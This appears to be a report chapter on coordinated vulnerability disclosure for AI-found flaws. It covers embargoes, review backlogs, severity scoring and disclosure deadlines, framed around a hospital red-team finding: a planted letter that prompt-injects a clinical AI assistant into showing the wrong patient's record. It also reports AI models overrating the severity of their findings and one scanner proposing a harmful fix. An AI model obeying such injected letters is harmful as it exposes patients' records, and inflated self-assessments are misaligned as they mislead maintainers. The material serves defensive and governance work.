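In late April 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found two flaws in the Linux kernel, together called Dirty Frag, that let an ordinary user take full control of most Linux systems. Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026) reports that he told the kernel maintainers privately on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to a public mailing list. Kernel developers often fix flaws this way, publishing the patch without drawing attention to its security importance. On 7 May, Kim gave the details to the Linux distributions on Openwall's private list, under an embargo until 12 May.

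The embargo lasted less than a day. On 7 May, someone using the name SiCk published a working exploit for one of the flaws. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* attributes the broken embargo to third parties who had independently discovered the same class of flaw, and presents it as evidence that nobody can contain such information any more.

*Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026) gives a different account, in which SiCk read the public fix after another researcher pointed out its resemblance to Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that had become public a week earlier. SiCk also told iTnews that they knew nothing of the embargo and had used no AI. In *Re*, James (2026) thanked SiCk for correcting the record and said the case showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits. SiCk's account is self-reported but plausible, because anyone could read the fix.

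By that account, nobody inside the embargo leaked anything. Openwall normally considers a flaw public once the fix is in a public repository, though it occasionally makes exceptions, including for some kernel flaws. jefftk (2026) gave the fix to three AI models in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, and all three recognised that it mattered for security. When he gave them only the changed code, one was sure it was a security fix, one thought it probably was, and one thought it probably wasn't. He ran each test once, so the results show only that searching for security fixes this way is possible.

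According to the timeline quoted in *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early* (2026), Kim and the distributions had agreed that he would publish if a third party released an exploit during the embargo. After SiCk published an exploit that used one of the two flaws, Kim published both with the distribution maintainers' consent, although the kernel did not yet contain a fix for the other. Administrators could protect themselves by disabling parts of the system, but this could stop secure network connections and some shared file systems from working. Microsoft soon saw limited attacks that may have used Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

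Agreeing on a fallback in advance saved time, but this fallback had a drawback. Kim could have published the protective steps first and the full exploit later. It is hard to say how much that would have helped, because his patch for the second flaw was already public.

The hospital's vendor could also reveal the flaw in its release notes. If it announced that it had "stopped letters from giving the assistant instructions" before every hospital had the update, attackers would know what to try on the hospitals still without it. The containment plan therefore has to cover the fix and any text that describes it.

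### Project Glasswing's sharing rules

A contract can keep a finding from people who need it. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 large companies and infrastructure operators access to Mythos, a model that finds vulnerabilities. The original rules required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz reports that the partners had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets.

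In May, Anthropic relaxed the rules to let partners say they belong to the programme and decide for themselves whether to share findings, tools and code. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* lists the permitted recipients as other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. Partners must still allow reasonable time for patches and limit details that attackers could use.

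US congressman Josh Gottheimer had argued in a letter to Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks. A small bank may run the same vulnerable software as a Glasswing partner but have no access to Mythos. Some large US banks were passing findings to smaller ones, according to Quartz, but the smaller banks still depended on the larger ones' goodwill. The new rules don't resolve a criticism reported by The Next Web, that partners still learn of flaws before everyone else.

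Neither article names an organisation that suffered an attack because a partner kept quiet, so we can't tell from them how much harm the old rules did. Gottheimer's argument is still persuasive when the outsider could have acted on a warning. The hospital should check, preferably before the test, whether its vendor contract has a confidentiality clause that would prevent it from warning other hospitals.

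### When to tell more people

Every extra person could leak the finding. But a short list protects less if outsiders are likely to discover the flaw anyway. Suppose each of *n* people has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, and *q* is the chance that an outsider finds it during the embargo. The chance that it gets out is then:

1 − (1 − *q*) × 0.99ⁿ

If the chance of rediscovery, *q*, is 5%, increasing the list from 10 people to 50 raises the chance that the finding gets out before disclosure from 14% to 43%. If *q* is 80%, the same increase raises it only from 82% to 88%. The numbers are invented, and real leaks aren't independent, but the example shows why the chance of rediscovery should affect the size of the list.

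In new documentation in May 2026, Linux kernel developers told people to treat flaws found with AI as public because several researchers tend to find them at the same time, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that private reports waste time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Finders can't see what others have already reported, so maintainers receive the same flaw repeatedly. The finder should still keep the working demonstration private, according to Larabel (2026) in *Linux Kernel Adds Documentation For What Qualifies As A Security Bug*.

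jefftk adds that an embargo limits who can help with a fix and can make a problem seem less urgent than it is. In the Dirty Frag case, a second researcher reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim did.

The decision to tell more people should depend as much on what they can do with the information as on the risk of a leak. Openwall asks finders to consider, before posting, what recipients could reasonably do during the embargo. Other hospitals could turn off outside letters within minutes without seeing the planted lines, so warning them is probably worth the risk. If they couldn't turn off letters, an early warning would help them less and could still alert an attacker. Keeping defenders uninformed has much less benefit once attackers are using the flaw.

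### The hospital's containment plan

Rao signs this plan on the evening of the test. It uses a code name so that the file name and subject lines reveal nothing.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | "Finding 7", confirmed on the live system on 22 February 2027 |
| Owner | Anil Rao, chief information officer. His deputy is Helen Dobbs, security manager. |
| May read the write-up | Rao, Dobbs, Judith Marsh, Martin Kell, red-team lead Colin Weir, testers Ruth Tovey and Owen Pike, administrator Peter Lamb, and the hospital's lawyer |
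| Holds the planted letter | Lamb. Rao must agree each time somebody wants to open it. |
| Copies elsewhere | The test copy, and probably the vendor's and model developer's logs |
| Labels | TLP:AMBER+STRICT for the write-up and TLP:RED for the letter, each with a plain explanation |
| Storage | An encrypted folder for the write-up, without patient details, and a separate encrypted archive for the letter. Nobody sends either by ordinary email. |
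| AI tools | Nobody enters the finding into an AI tool, except to repeat the attack in the test copy. |
| Answer for staff | "The assistant cannot read outside letters at the moment. Please read them yourself." |
| Outside contacts | The security teams at the vendor and the model's developer, and CERT/CC. Nobody contacts them about the finding without release approval. |
| Proof of date | Weir gives the lawyer a hash of the write-up and a random number on 23 February. Lamb stores the number with the write-up. |
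| End date | 8 March 2027, unless Rao extends the plan in writing and gives a reason |
| If a copy gets out | Whoever notices phones Rao immediately. Lamb closes any access that made the leak possible, and Dobbs finds out who received the copy. Marsh checks whether it contained patient data. |
| If an outsider publishes the attack or attackers use it | Rao requests release approval the same day for a warning that Weir has already drafted. It tells other hospitals to turn off outside letters and leaves out the planted lines. |

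## Approving a finding for release outside the team

On the morning after the test, red-team lead Colin Weir asks for permission to tell the vendor about the planted letter. Before answering, the hospital should reproduce the finding, rate its severity, decide whether it is high-impact, work out whom it could harm, and choose the recipients and the level of detail. It should then record an approval that covers only that release. This takes an afternoon for one finding. Anthropic can't work at that pace because its models have produced almost 38,000 possible findings. Its figures are the best public evidence of what happens when there are more findings than reviewers can check.

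### Reproducing the finding

Someone other than the finder should repeat the attack. Ruth Tovey wrote the letter, so Owen Pike tries it 50 times in a fresh test copy that runs the same version of the assistant as the live system. The assistant shows the wrong patient's record 31 times. The report should give both numbers, because an engineer who tries the letter once and sees nothing wrong may close the case. Even 50 failures wouldn't rule out the attack, because a letter that works one time in 20 would still fail all 50 attempts in about 8% of such tests.

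OpenAI's peer review follows the same principle. A security engineer checks flaws found by a machine, and a second engineer checks flaws found by a person. It is less clear who should review a flaw that an engineer found with an AI tool. If the tool counts as the finder, the engineer who ran it and wants the result to be real could also be the reviewer. The hospital should treat whoever ran the tool as the finder. OpenAI's policy also doesn't name anyone who can refuse a release, and the company reserves the right to depart from the policy.

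Anthropic gives most of this work to six outside security firms. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainers. The firms have no stake in whether a finding is real, although Anthropic hires them and warns that they sometimes make mistakes.

Outside review also means another company learns of each flaw before the maintainer does. If the hospital wanted a firm to check its letter, it would need release approval for that too.

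### Rating its severity

Security teams usually rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. The base score combines how easy the attack is with its effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The planted letter shows how poorly CVSS can fit an AI flaw. Under version 3.1, the attack works over a network, is simple, needs no account and depends on a doctor asking for a summary. The score is 4.3 if the rater treats the exposure of one wrong record as a limited loss of confidentiality, and 6.5 if the rater treats it as a high loss because medical records are so sensitive. It rises to 7.4 if the rater also decides the damage spreads from the assistant to a separate system, the record store. Sensible raters could therefore disagree about whether the letter is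 medium or high.

CVSS also doesn't measure how many other companies' assistants the letter works on, and its only way to reflect how often the letter works is the choice between low and high attack complexity. It doesn't help with the missing drug allergy, which involves no attacker.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) describes a risk assessment of a clinical AI assistant in which researchers scored prompt injection using the ratings of similar published vulnerabilities. The resulting score is therefore based on flaws in other products.

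*LLM in the Middle* (2025) compares CVSS with a risk rating from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Six threats were rated critical under OWASP's method and none under CVSS. Most of the jailbreaks shared one severity level, so the level would not help an approver decide which to worry about.

*SkillVetBench* (2026) tested add-on instructions for AI agents. The instructions that exposed data averaged only 1.84 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale, although a language model acting as judge found them suspicious. The judge could be wrong, so this disagreement alone doesn't prove that the scores are too low.

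AI models often overrate the severity of their own findings. Outside firms, with a little help from Anthropic's staff, checked 1,752 findings that Anthropic's Mythos model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* covers 27 flaws with published records. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, and only one kept that rating. Maintainers or independent scorers disagreed with Mythos on 14 of the 27, and in 13 cases Mythos had rated the flaw too high. For example, it rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Conditions like that are hard to see from source code alone.

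Asking a model to rate a finding several times may not make the rating more accurate. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) includes a benchmark of 240 real bug reports with vendor-confirmed scores, and the models' errors tended to run in consistent directions, so averaging several answers would keep the bias. A person who knows how the hospital uses the assistant should set the rating and record the reasons next to it.

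The vendor may still disagree with the severity rating. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating but makes exceptions, such as when there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. OpenAI may disclose a flaw publicly if it and the vendor disagree substantially about severity. The vendor knows the product better than the hospital does but benefits from a low rating, so the hospital should ask which fact justifies it.

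### Deciding whether it is high-impact

The approver needs to know what effect the release would have, as well as how severe the flaw is. Publishing a medium-severity flaw that nobody has patched can do far more harm than publishing a critical one that every user has already patched.

A team can call a finding high-impact if an attacker could use it to cause serious harm, releasing it would make the attack easier, and some people at risk can't yet protect themselves. Serious harm includes injury, exposure of health records and loss of an essential service. If the team doesn't know whether one of the three conditions holds, the team should assume it does until someone checks.

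| Question | The planted letter | The missing drug allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Could an attacker use it to cause serious harm? | Yes, by exposing medical records | No, as far as the team knows. The assistant makes the mistake by itself. |
| Would release make an attack easier? | Yes. Anyone could paste the lines into another letter. | No |
| Are people at risk unable to protect themselves? | Yes. Other hospitals still let the assistant read outside letters. | Yes, until somebody tells their doctors to check allergies in the full record |
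| Is it high-impact? | Yes | No, but it is urgent |

The missing allergy could kill a patient and keeping it secret would protect nobody, so the team should ask for approval to report it widely the same day. For the letter, the team should restrict the proof of concept and refer the decision to a senior person.

The letter may also work on other companies' assistants, which would make an early release more dangerous. The team can check this only on products it has permission to attack.

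### Choosing who hears and how much

Weir lists the people a leak could harm. The hospital's own 12,000 patients are safer now that the assistant can't read outside letters, but patients at other hospitals are not. He also lists the people silence could harm. They are mostly the same patients, so the hospital shouldn't simply wait.

The approver should ask what each possible recipient could do with the information and how little of it they would need. The vendor needs the planted lines and the success rate, while other hospitals need only the advice to turn off outside letters. A conference audience can't protect any patients yet, so the approver shouldn't release anything to it.

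The approver should check how the finding will be sent as well as who will receive it. OpenAI avoids public bug trackers by default and prefers a vendor's security email address or a private reporting form. The approver should also open the exact files that the team will send, because even the right recipients shouldn't receive either of the two real patients' records.

### When the finding concerns the approver's own product

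Anil Rao, the chief information officer, runs both the containment plan and the assistant. A report might embarrass him, or he might want to send it quickly to shift blame to the vendor. The hospital therefore gives the decision to Frances Hale, the medical director, who is responsible for patients' safety and doesn't manage the assistant. Rao adds her to the access list and gives her the technical facts, but he has no vote.

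An AI developer that finds a flaw in its own model has the same problem. Neither the head of the product nor anyone whose bonus depends on its launch should decide whether to release the finding. A security or risk executive who reports separately to the board is a better choice. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies for the flaws they find offer little guidance here because they cover other people's software.

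If Hale refuses, she should write down the reason, what would change her mind and when she will review the decision. Weir can appeal to the chair of the board's audit committee, who doesn't report to Hale. The chair has two working days to answer, or four hours if attackers are using the flaw, and can approve a smaller release than the one Weir requested. The finding stays contained during the appeal.

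An appeal to an outsider such as CERT/CC would itself be a release, so the hospital should agree in advance that Weir may take an unresolved appeal there and specify what he may send. Without such a route, a dispute can continue until someone powerful takes an interest, which few red teams can count on. Quartz reported, for example, that Anthropic relaxed the sharing rules for Project Glasswing amid pressure from lawmakers.

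Hale approves the vendor report the same day:

> I approve sending version 3 of the Finding 7 write-up to Laura Finch, head of security at the vendor, and the planted letter to her engineer Sam Orton, each by encrypted message. I have opened both files and found no patient details. This approval does not cover the model's developer, other hospitals, CERT/CC or any later version.
>
> Frances Hale, medical director, 23 February 2027, 3.20 pm

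Weir needs a separate approval for the warning to other hospitals. The warning goes to different people and leaves out the planted lines, so Hale has to weigh a different risk.

### Anthropic's figures for November 2026

Anthropic publishes how many suspected flaws its models have found in open-source software, and how many of those have reached each later stage, up to a fix. The counts are as of 2 November 2026.

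| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 | 36.6% of all reports |
| Reported directly to maintainers | 3,225 | 63.4% of all reports |
| All reports | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of all reports |
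| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of all reports |

A candidate is a crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet. The firms did not independently check the direct reports, which may include false positives.

Anthropic calls human review the step that limits its pace, and the numbers support this. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates by 22 May and reviewed about 4,500 more over the next 164 days, or 27 a day. At that pace, they would need more than three years to clear the remaining 31,590, even if the models found nothing new. The backlog grew by about 10,500 during those 164 days, although the November count covers more models than the May one.

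Reporting is a bottleneck, as well as review. The firms confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports followed their review. Some of the rest are duplicates or flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, but Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report many confirmed bugs.

Maintainers then need time to write fixes, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down. More reviewers would find more of the real flaws but would also send more work to maintainers who are already behind. Anthropic doesn't separate patches for reviewed findings from patches for unreviewed ones, so the figures can't show whether a reviewed report is more likely to lead to a fix.

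### Why the 94.2% may not hold for the rest

Multiplying the 31,590 unreviewed candidates by 94.2% to estimate that almost 30,000 are real would be valid only if Anthropic had chosen the reviewed candidates at random.

Anthropic prioritises findings that look high or critical in severity. In May, Mythos had rated 27% of its candidates high or critical, but these made up roughly nine in ten of the candidates that people had checked. Echo, the security company whose analysis Help Net Security reported, warned that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample. If only half of the unreviewed candidates were valid, about 57% of all 37,966 candidates would be valid.

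Anthropic also counts duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers won't fix as "valid". An approver who reads "94.2% confirmed" might expect nearly every report to lead to a useful fix, but the figure doesn't measure that.

Curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, provided a small test of unreviewed findings in November 2026, when Anthropic's scanner sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated 44 of them low. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he and the other maintainers confirmed five (11.1%) as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others weren't bugs, and the last was completely wrong, with a suggested fix that would have created the reported vulnerability.

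So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) described a real problem, which is close to Anthropic's rate, but few of those problems were vulnerabilities. Curl is only one project, is unusually well tested, and had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports better results from an earlier check of the scanner, in which penetration testers examined 97 findings from 48 projects and judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine duplicates and one was invalid. But all 97 had high or critical ratings, so they are weak evidence about the low-rated findings that curl received.

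Anthropic could settle much of this by asking the firms to review a random sample of 400 of the remaining candidates. That would take them about two weeks at their recent pace and would estimate the share that are valid to within about five percentage points.

### Maintainers who ask for unreviewed findings

Some maintainers would rather have every finding now than wait for someone to check it. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, describe how this began at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Three Anthropic researchers checked the first flaw Claude found. By the time they had reported it, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser.

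Mozilla then encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and the work uncovered 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla's team said that short test cases, detailed proofs of concept and suggested fixes helped it trust the reports. Mozilla has its own security researchers, so its experience may not apply to a project with two volunteers.

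In October 2026, Anthropic turned the exception into a free service called OSS Scanner, which sends reports to maintainers without human review. Projects must apply, and Anthropic intends the service for teams that can already keep up with verified reports. Participating projects can guide how the scanner rates severity, pause the reports, or leave. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, said the reports his team got from Anthropic were as good as those from people, and sometimes better.

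Some of the 3,225 direct reports apparently went to maintainers who hadn't asked for unreviewed findings, though. Anthropic writes that it sends some findings without the independent check, and that this "also happens" when maintainers request them. It doesn't say how many it sent without a request.

Unreviewed reports can also duplicate each other. In early October, Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reported that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports on request, well above the November total for all direct reports. Anthropic says its November totals fell because it stopped counting many reports that it had found to be duplicates and some that it had withdrawn. Maintainers had already spent time reading the duplicates.

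Anthropic expects more from people who report flaws to it than it does from its own reports to others. Its bug bounty requires researchers to validate every vulnerability, and it may close theoretical reports written by AI. The two standards are compatible if the recipient chooses which one applies, but Anthropic should then send unreviewed reports only to people who have asked for them.

A red team can treat a batch of unreviewed findings as one release if the approver knows who will receive it, by which private route, and which project and types of finding it covers. The approver should see a written request for the unreviewed findings from someone entitled to speak for the project. That request allows the team to skip only the technical review. If the hospital's agent had access to patient records while producing the batch, someone still has to check the files for patient data, since a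 maintainer can't waive a patient's privacy.

### curl and the cost of poor reports

Curl used to pay people who reported vulnerabilities. In January 2026, it received seven submissions in 16 hours, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). Of the 20 it had received so far that year, some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the bounty to remove the incentive for badly researched reports, many of them written with AI.

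He had tried milder measures first. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming reduced the problem but did not end it.

The poor reports then almost disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how curl returned in March to HackerOne, the platform it had used to receive reports, and soon confirmed 15 to 16% of the reports as vulnerabilities. It is hard to attribute this change to the end of the bounty, because maintainers of other projects saw it too, and Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen (*New problem*) that the main cause was better AI tools.

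Better reports created more work for curl, which by April was receiving them at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that each takes hours or days to assess. For several days in October, about ten arrived each day. If each took four hours, assessing them would take five people working full-time.

Good AI-written reports can still waste a maintainer's time. Stenberg complains in *ignore the slop* (2026) that they run to hundreds of lines and that AI tools still struggle to tell a bug from a vulnerability. He prefers a report that opens with a brief human-written explanation. The hospital's approver could ask Weir to write that explanation himself, which would also show whether he understands the finding.

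An overloaded project may not accept a report. As Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), curl refused all vulnerability reports, including those sent by email, from 1 July until 3 August. He later judged the break a success in *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026), but anyone who found a serious flaw in July would have had to wait or get a new approval to tell someone else.

Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public and kept only high and critical ones private, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. This lets more people help with minor flaws, but whether attackers see a report can now depend on its severity rating. Stenberg posted all 45 of the scanner's claimed vulnerabilities on GitHub under this policy. Before approving a "private" report, the approver should check how the recipient handles reports of that severity.

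## Setting the disclosure timetable

Frances Hale's approval lets Colin Weir send the planted letter to the vendor, but it doesn't set a deadline for the vendor's fix or a date when the hospital may tell everyone else. The report needs both. Teams that report vulnerabilities often take their dates from a published policy, and two of the best-known policies changed in November 2026. The law also sets some deadlines that no approver can change.

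### What a deadline does

A disclosure deadline is the date on which the finder plans to publish a vulnerability's details, whether or not anyone has fixed it. Without one, the vendor decides when outsiders learn of the flaw and may have little reason to hurry.

For more than a decade, Google's security researchers reported flaws without giving vendors a deadline to fix them. Google Project Zero (2019), the company's team for finding flaws in widely used software, reports that many fixes took over six months and that some flaws were never fixed. After the team introduced a 90-day deadline, one vendor responded 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Google doesn't name either vendor, and both may have had other reasons to improve.

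A deadline set in advance spares the finder from negotiating a date and gives the maintainer one to plan around. An engineer at a large company can also use it to get staff and money for the fix. But a maintainer may fix a flaw that has a deadline before a worse one that doesn't. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have done this with its reports.

A disclosure deadline limits how long users can unknowingly run flawed software. It also puts them at risk, because attackers can read the details if the deadline passes without a fix. Project Zero argues that this rarely helps attackers much, since a real attack usually needs several flaws and a lot of further work. That argument doesn't apply to the planted letter, which needs no further work.

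Willis (2021) gives three aims for Project Zero's deadlines: faster patches, more thorough patches, and quicker installation by users. A short deadline encourages faster patches but can make them less thorough. For example, the hospital's vendor could quickly block the exact lines in the letter but leave the assistant open to the same attack with different wording.

Hale still has to approve publication separately when the deadline arrives. If she could postpone publication whenever she liked, the vendor would stop taking the deadline seriously. The hospital should therefore list the acceptable reasons for a delay before it sends the report.

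### The policies of Anthropic, Project Zero and OpenAI

Project Zero announced its new policy on 13 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that Anthropic followed on 16 November with shorter deadlines for flaws its models find in other people's software. OpenAI's policy dates from September 2025 and sets no deadline.

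| | Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 days for the rest | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 | None |
| If a patch comes first | Full details about 30 days after the patch | Details on the original date | Usually when the vendor agrees |
| If attackers are using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days, under a separate Google policy | May publish without the vendor's consent |
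| If nobody replies | Escalation to an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publication on the normal date | Publication on the normal date | May publish without consent |
| Extra time | 14 days on request if the maintainer is making progress, or 7 days during an attack | No grace period, but rare exceptions for hardware | No fixed rule |

Anthropic previously allowed 90 days for a fix, waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full details, and escalated after 30 days of silence. Under the new policy, it aims to share details publicly with defenders at 30 or 45 days, or when a patch appears, if sooner. The policy gives no separate date for full details if a patch never appears.

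Anthropic will agree on a different timetable for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. If a flaw affects many projects, Anthropic aims to warn all of them before going public. This would apply to the planted letter if it worked on several companies' assistants.

Project Zero calls its policy "Full X", where X is the number of days before disclosure. The team used to allow 90 days for a fix and then wait another 30 for users to install it. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) explains that the team dropped the extra 30 days because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The team also no longer wants to argue with vendors about whether they have fixed a flaw. It will record whether a fix exists, but a fix won't change the disclosure date.

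The new rule can give users more time to install a patch if the vendor is quick. In an example from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor patches a flaw on day 47 and the team publishes on day 77. Under Full 90, the team would publish on day 90. Similarly, a 60-day deadline means later publication than the old rule for any flaw the vendor fixes in under 30 days. But if the vendor finishes on day 59, users have only one day to install the patch before publication.

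Anthropic considers a flaw's severity when setting disclosure dates. Project Zero doesn't, because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. But severity does affect how much harm they can do once they find it, so it makes sense to want critical flaws fixed first. The practical problem with Anthropic's approach is that it generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who rates a high-severity flaw as medium gains 15 days. The hospital's own raters could rate the planted letter as either high or medium.

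A maintainer can't tell when OpenAI will make a flaw public. The company may also publish because a law requires it, and it states in its policy that the policy creates no contract and that nobody may rely on it.

None of these deadlines covers every AI finding. Anthropic excludes reports that no human has reviewed, such as those from its OSS Scanner. Help Net Security reported in October that if Anthropic later validates one of these reports, a deadline may start on the day the maintainers hear about the validation.

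Google also has a different rule for flaws in its own products that outsiders report through its reward programme. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000 will become public automatically, at least 30 days after the fix. An unfixed flaw is therefore never published automatically under this rule. Outsiders can still publish on their own after reasonable notice, and Project Zero applies its deadlines to Google's products too.

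### Whether somebody else will find the flaw

Anthropic and Project Zero both argue that AI has made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw. If an attacker finds it on day 20, a 90-day embargo leaves users exposed for 70 days without a warning.

In April 2026, the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online store for nothing. The store told him that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder. Nobody knows how many others found the flaw and didn't report it. But Anand chose this case as an example because it was extreme, and many people test online stores for this kind of mistake.

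Google says it now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. It doesn't say how much the total has grown, so the share of duplicates may not have risen. Anthropic reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no figure in its announcement.

In the early test of Anthropic's scanner, 11 of the 97 findings duplicated either known issues or other findings in the test. Other people had therefore reported at most 11% of the findings by then, though someone could have found more of them later.

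A simple calculation shows how much the rate matters. Suppose there is a fixed chance *p* that an attacker finds the flaw on any given day. The chance that an attacker finds it within *d* days is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵈ

| Chance per day | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| 1% | 26% | 45% | 60% |

These rates are invented because nobody has published a good estimate. A vendor that fixes the flaw in 30 days instead of 90 avoids a lot of risk at 1% a day, and much less at 0.1%. The benefit comes from the earlier fix, so if the vendor still takes 90 days, publishing on day 30 only makes the details available to every attacker for the remaining 60 days.

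### How quickly attackers use a patch

A patch shows which code the developers changed, and often why. With help from a language model, Anand turned the published security patches for React, a common tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. He believes this used to take skilled people days. He is an experienced researcher, so the example doesn't show that a beginner could do it.

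*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes broader data from Google's threat intelligence group, which saw attackers use 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The group suggests that most of the increase came from flaws that were already public. An AI agent had found one of these flaws, in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of publication, and five more did within a week.

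Only about one in 431 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 had known attacks, so most late patches probably do no harm. But a maintainer can't reliably tell in advance which flaw attackers will choose.

The BeyondTrust case strongly supports installing patches quickly but gives less support for publishing exploit details quickly. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches, announcements and proofs of concept, but their figures don't separate the three. If some attackers depend on a published proof of concept, holding it back for a month still protects some users.

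Project Zero also argues that defenders need details to test a fix or detect an attack, and can't study every patch as closely as attackers do. Anthropic's approach suits the hospital better, because defenders can get the useful details when a patch appears, while users still have 30 days before the full details come out.

The hospital's vendor updates the assistant on its own servers, so attackers can't compare the old and new versions as they could with open-source code. Keeping the letter secret after that fix would protect any hospital still waiting for the update.

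### Whether maintainers can keep up

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists the reports the team made in 2026 and the date each vendor closed its report, which is enough data to estimate how many vendors would miss a shorter deadline. The table uses the 3 November list and, for each deadline, includes only reports old enough to have reached it.

| Deadline | Reports old enough | Closed in time | Share |
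|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 84 | 18 | 21% |
| 60 days | 74 | 32 | 43% |
| 90 days | 46 | 37 | 80% |

If vendors keep this pace, Project Zero will publish more than half of its findings before a fix exists once the 60-day deadline takes effect, and almost four in five with a 30-day deadline. A few closed reports may be flaws that the vendor decided not to fix, since the list doesn't separate those from fixed ones.

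Vendors will probably fix bugs faster. They knew they had 90 days for these reports, and many of the closing dates reflect release schedules more than the difficulty of the repair. For example, Apple closed eight reports on 26 October, and Samsung's mobile division closed five on 6 October. Those companies could release updates more often. That may still be hard, as six other reports had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products.

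The loss of the 14-day grace period also matters. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period, which Project Zero has now removed. Project Zero had also argued that publishing unfixed flaws does little harm, assuming that there would be only a few of them and that exploits took a lot of work. That argument is much weaker if a 30-day deadline leaves many more flaws unfixed while AI makes exploits easier to develop.

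Open-source projects did better than many large companies. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero says that volunteer projects fixed every flaw the team reported in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. The public list matches her claim if she means the Linux kernel, the font library FreeType and the image library libheif. But that covers only ten reports in ten months, and the team's members often suggest a patch.

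Many projects receive far more reports than that. Anthropic sent reports to 680 open-source projects, and by November it knew of patches for only about one in eight. Some reports were recent or wrong, so the patch rate doesn't measure how many deadlines maintainers would miss. ITPro quotes the researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects maintainers to "burn out and give up". Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck says researchers had already found 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. He says security teams are well past the point where they can simply patch faster.

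If two volunteers can fix four serious flaws a month, a 30-day deadline is reasonable when they receive three a month. If they receive ten a month, they'll miss six deadlines in the first month, and the backlog will grow in the second. A 60-day deadline would only delay the problem. Anthropic has promised to agree on a pace with maintainers before it sends a large batch. If it keeps that promise, this should help them more than an extra two weeks per flaw.

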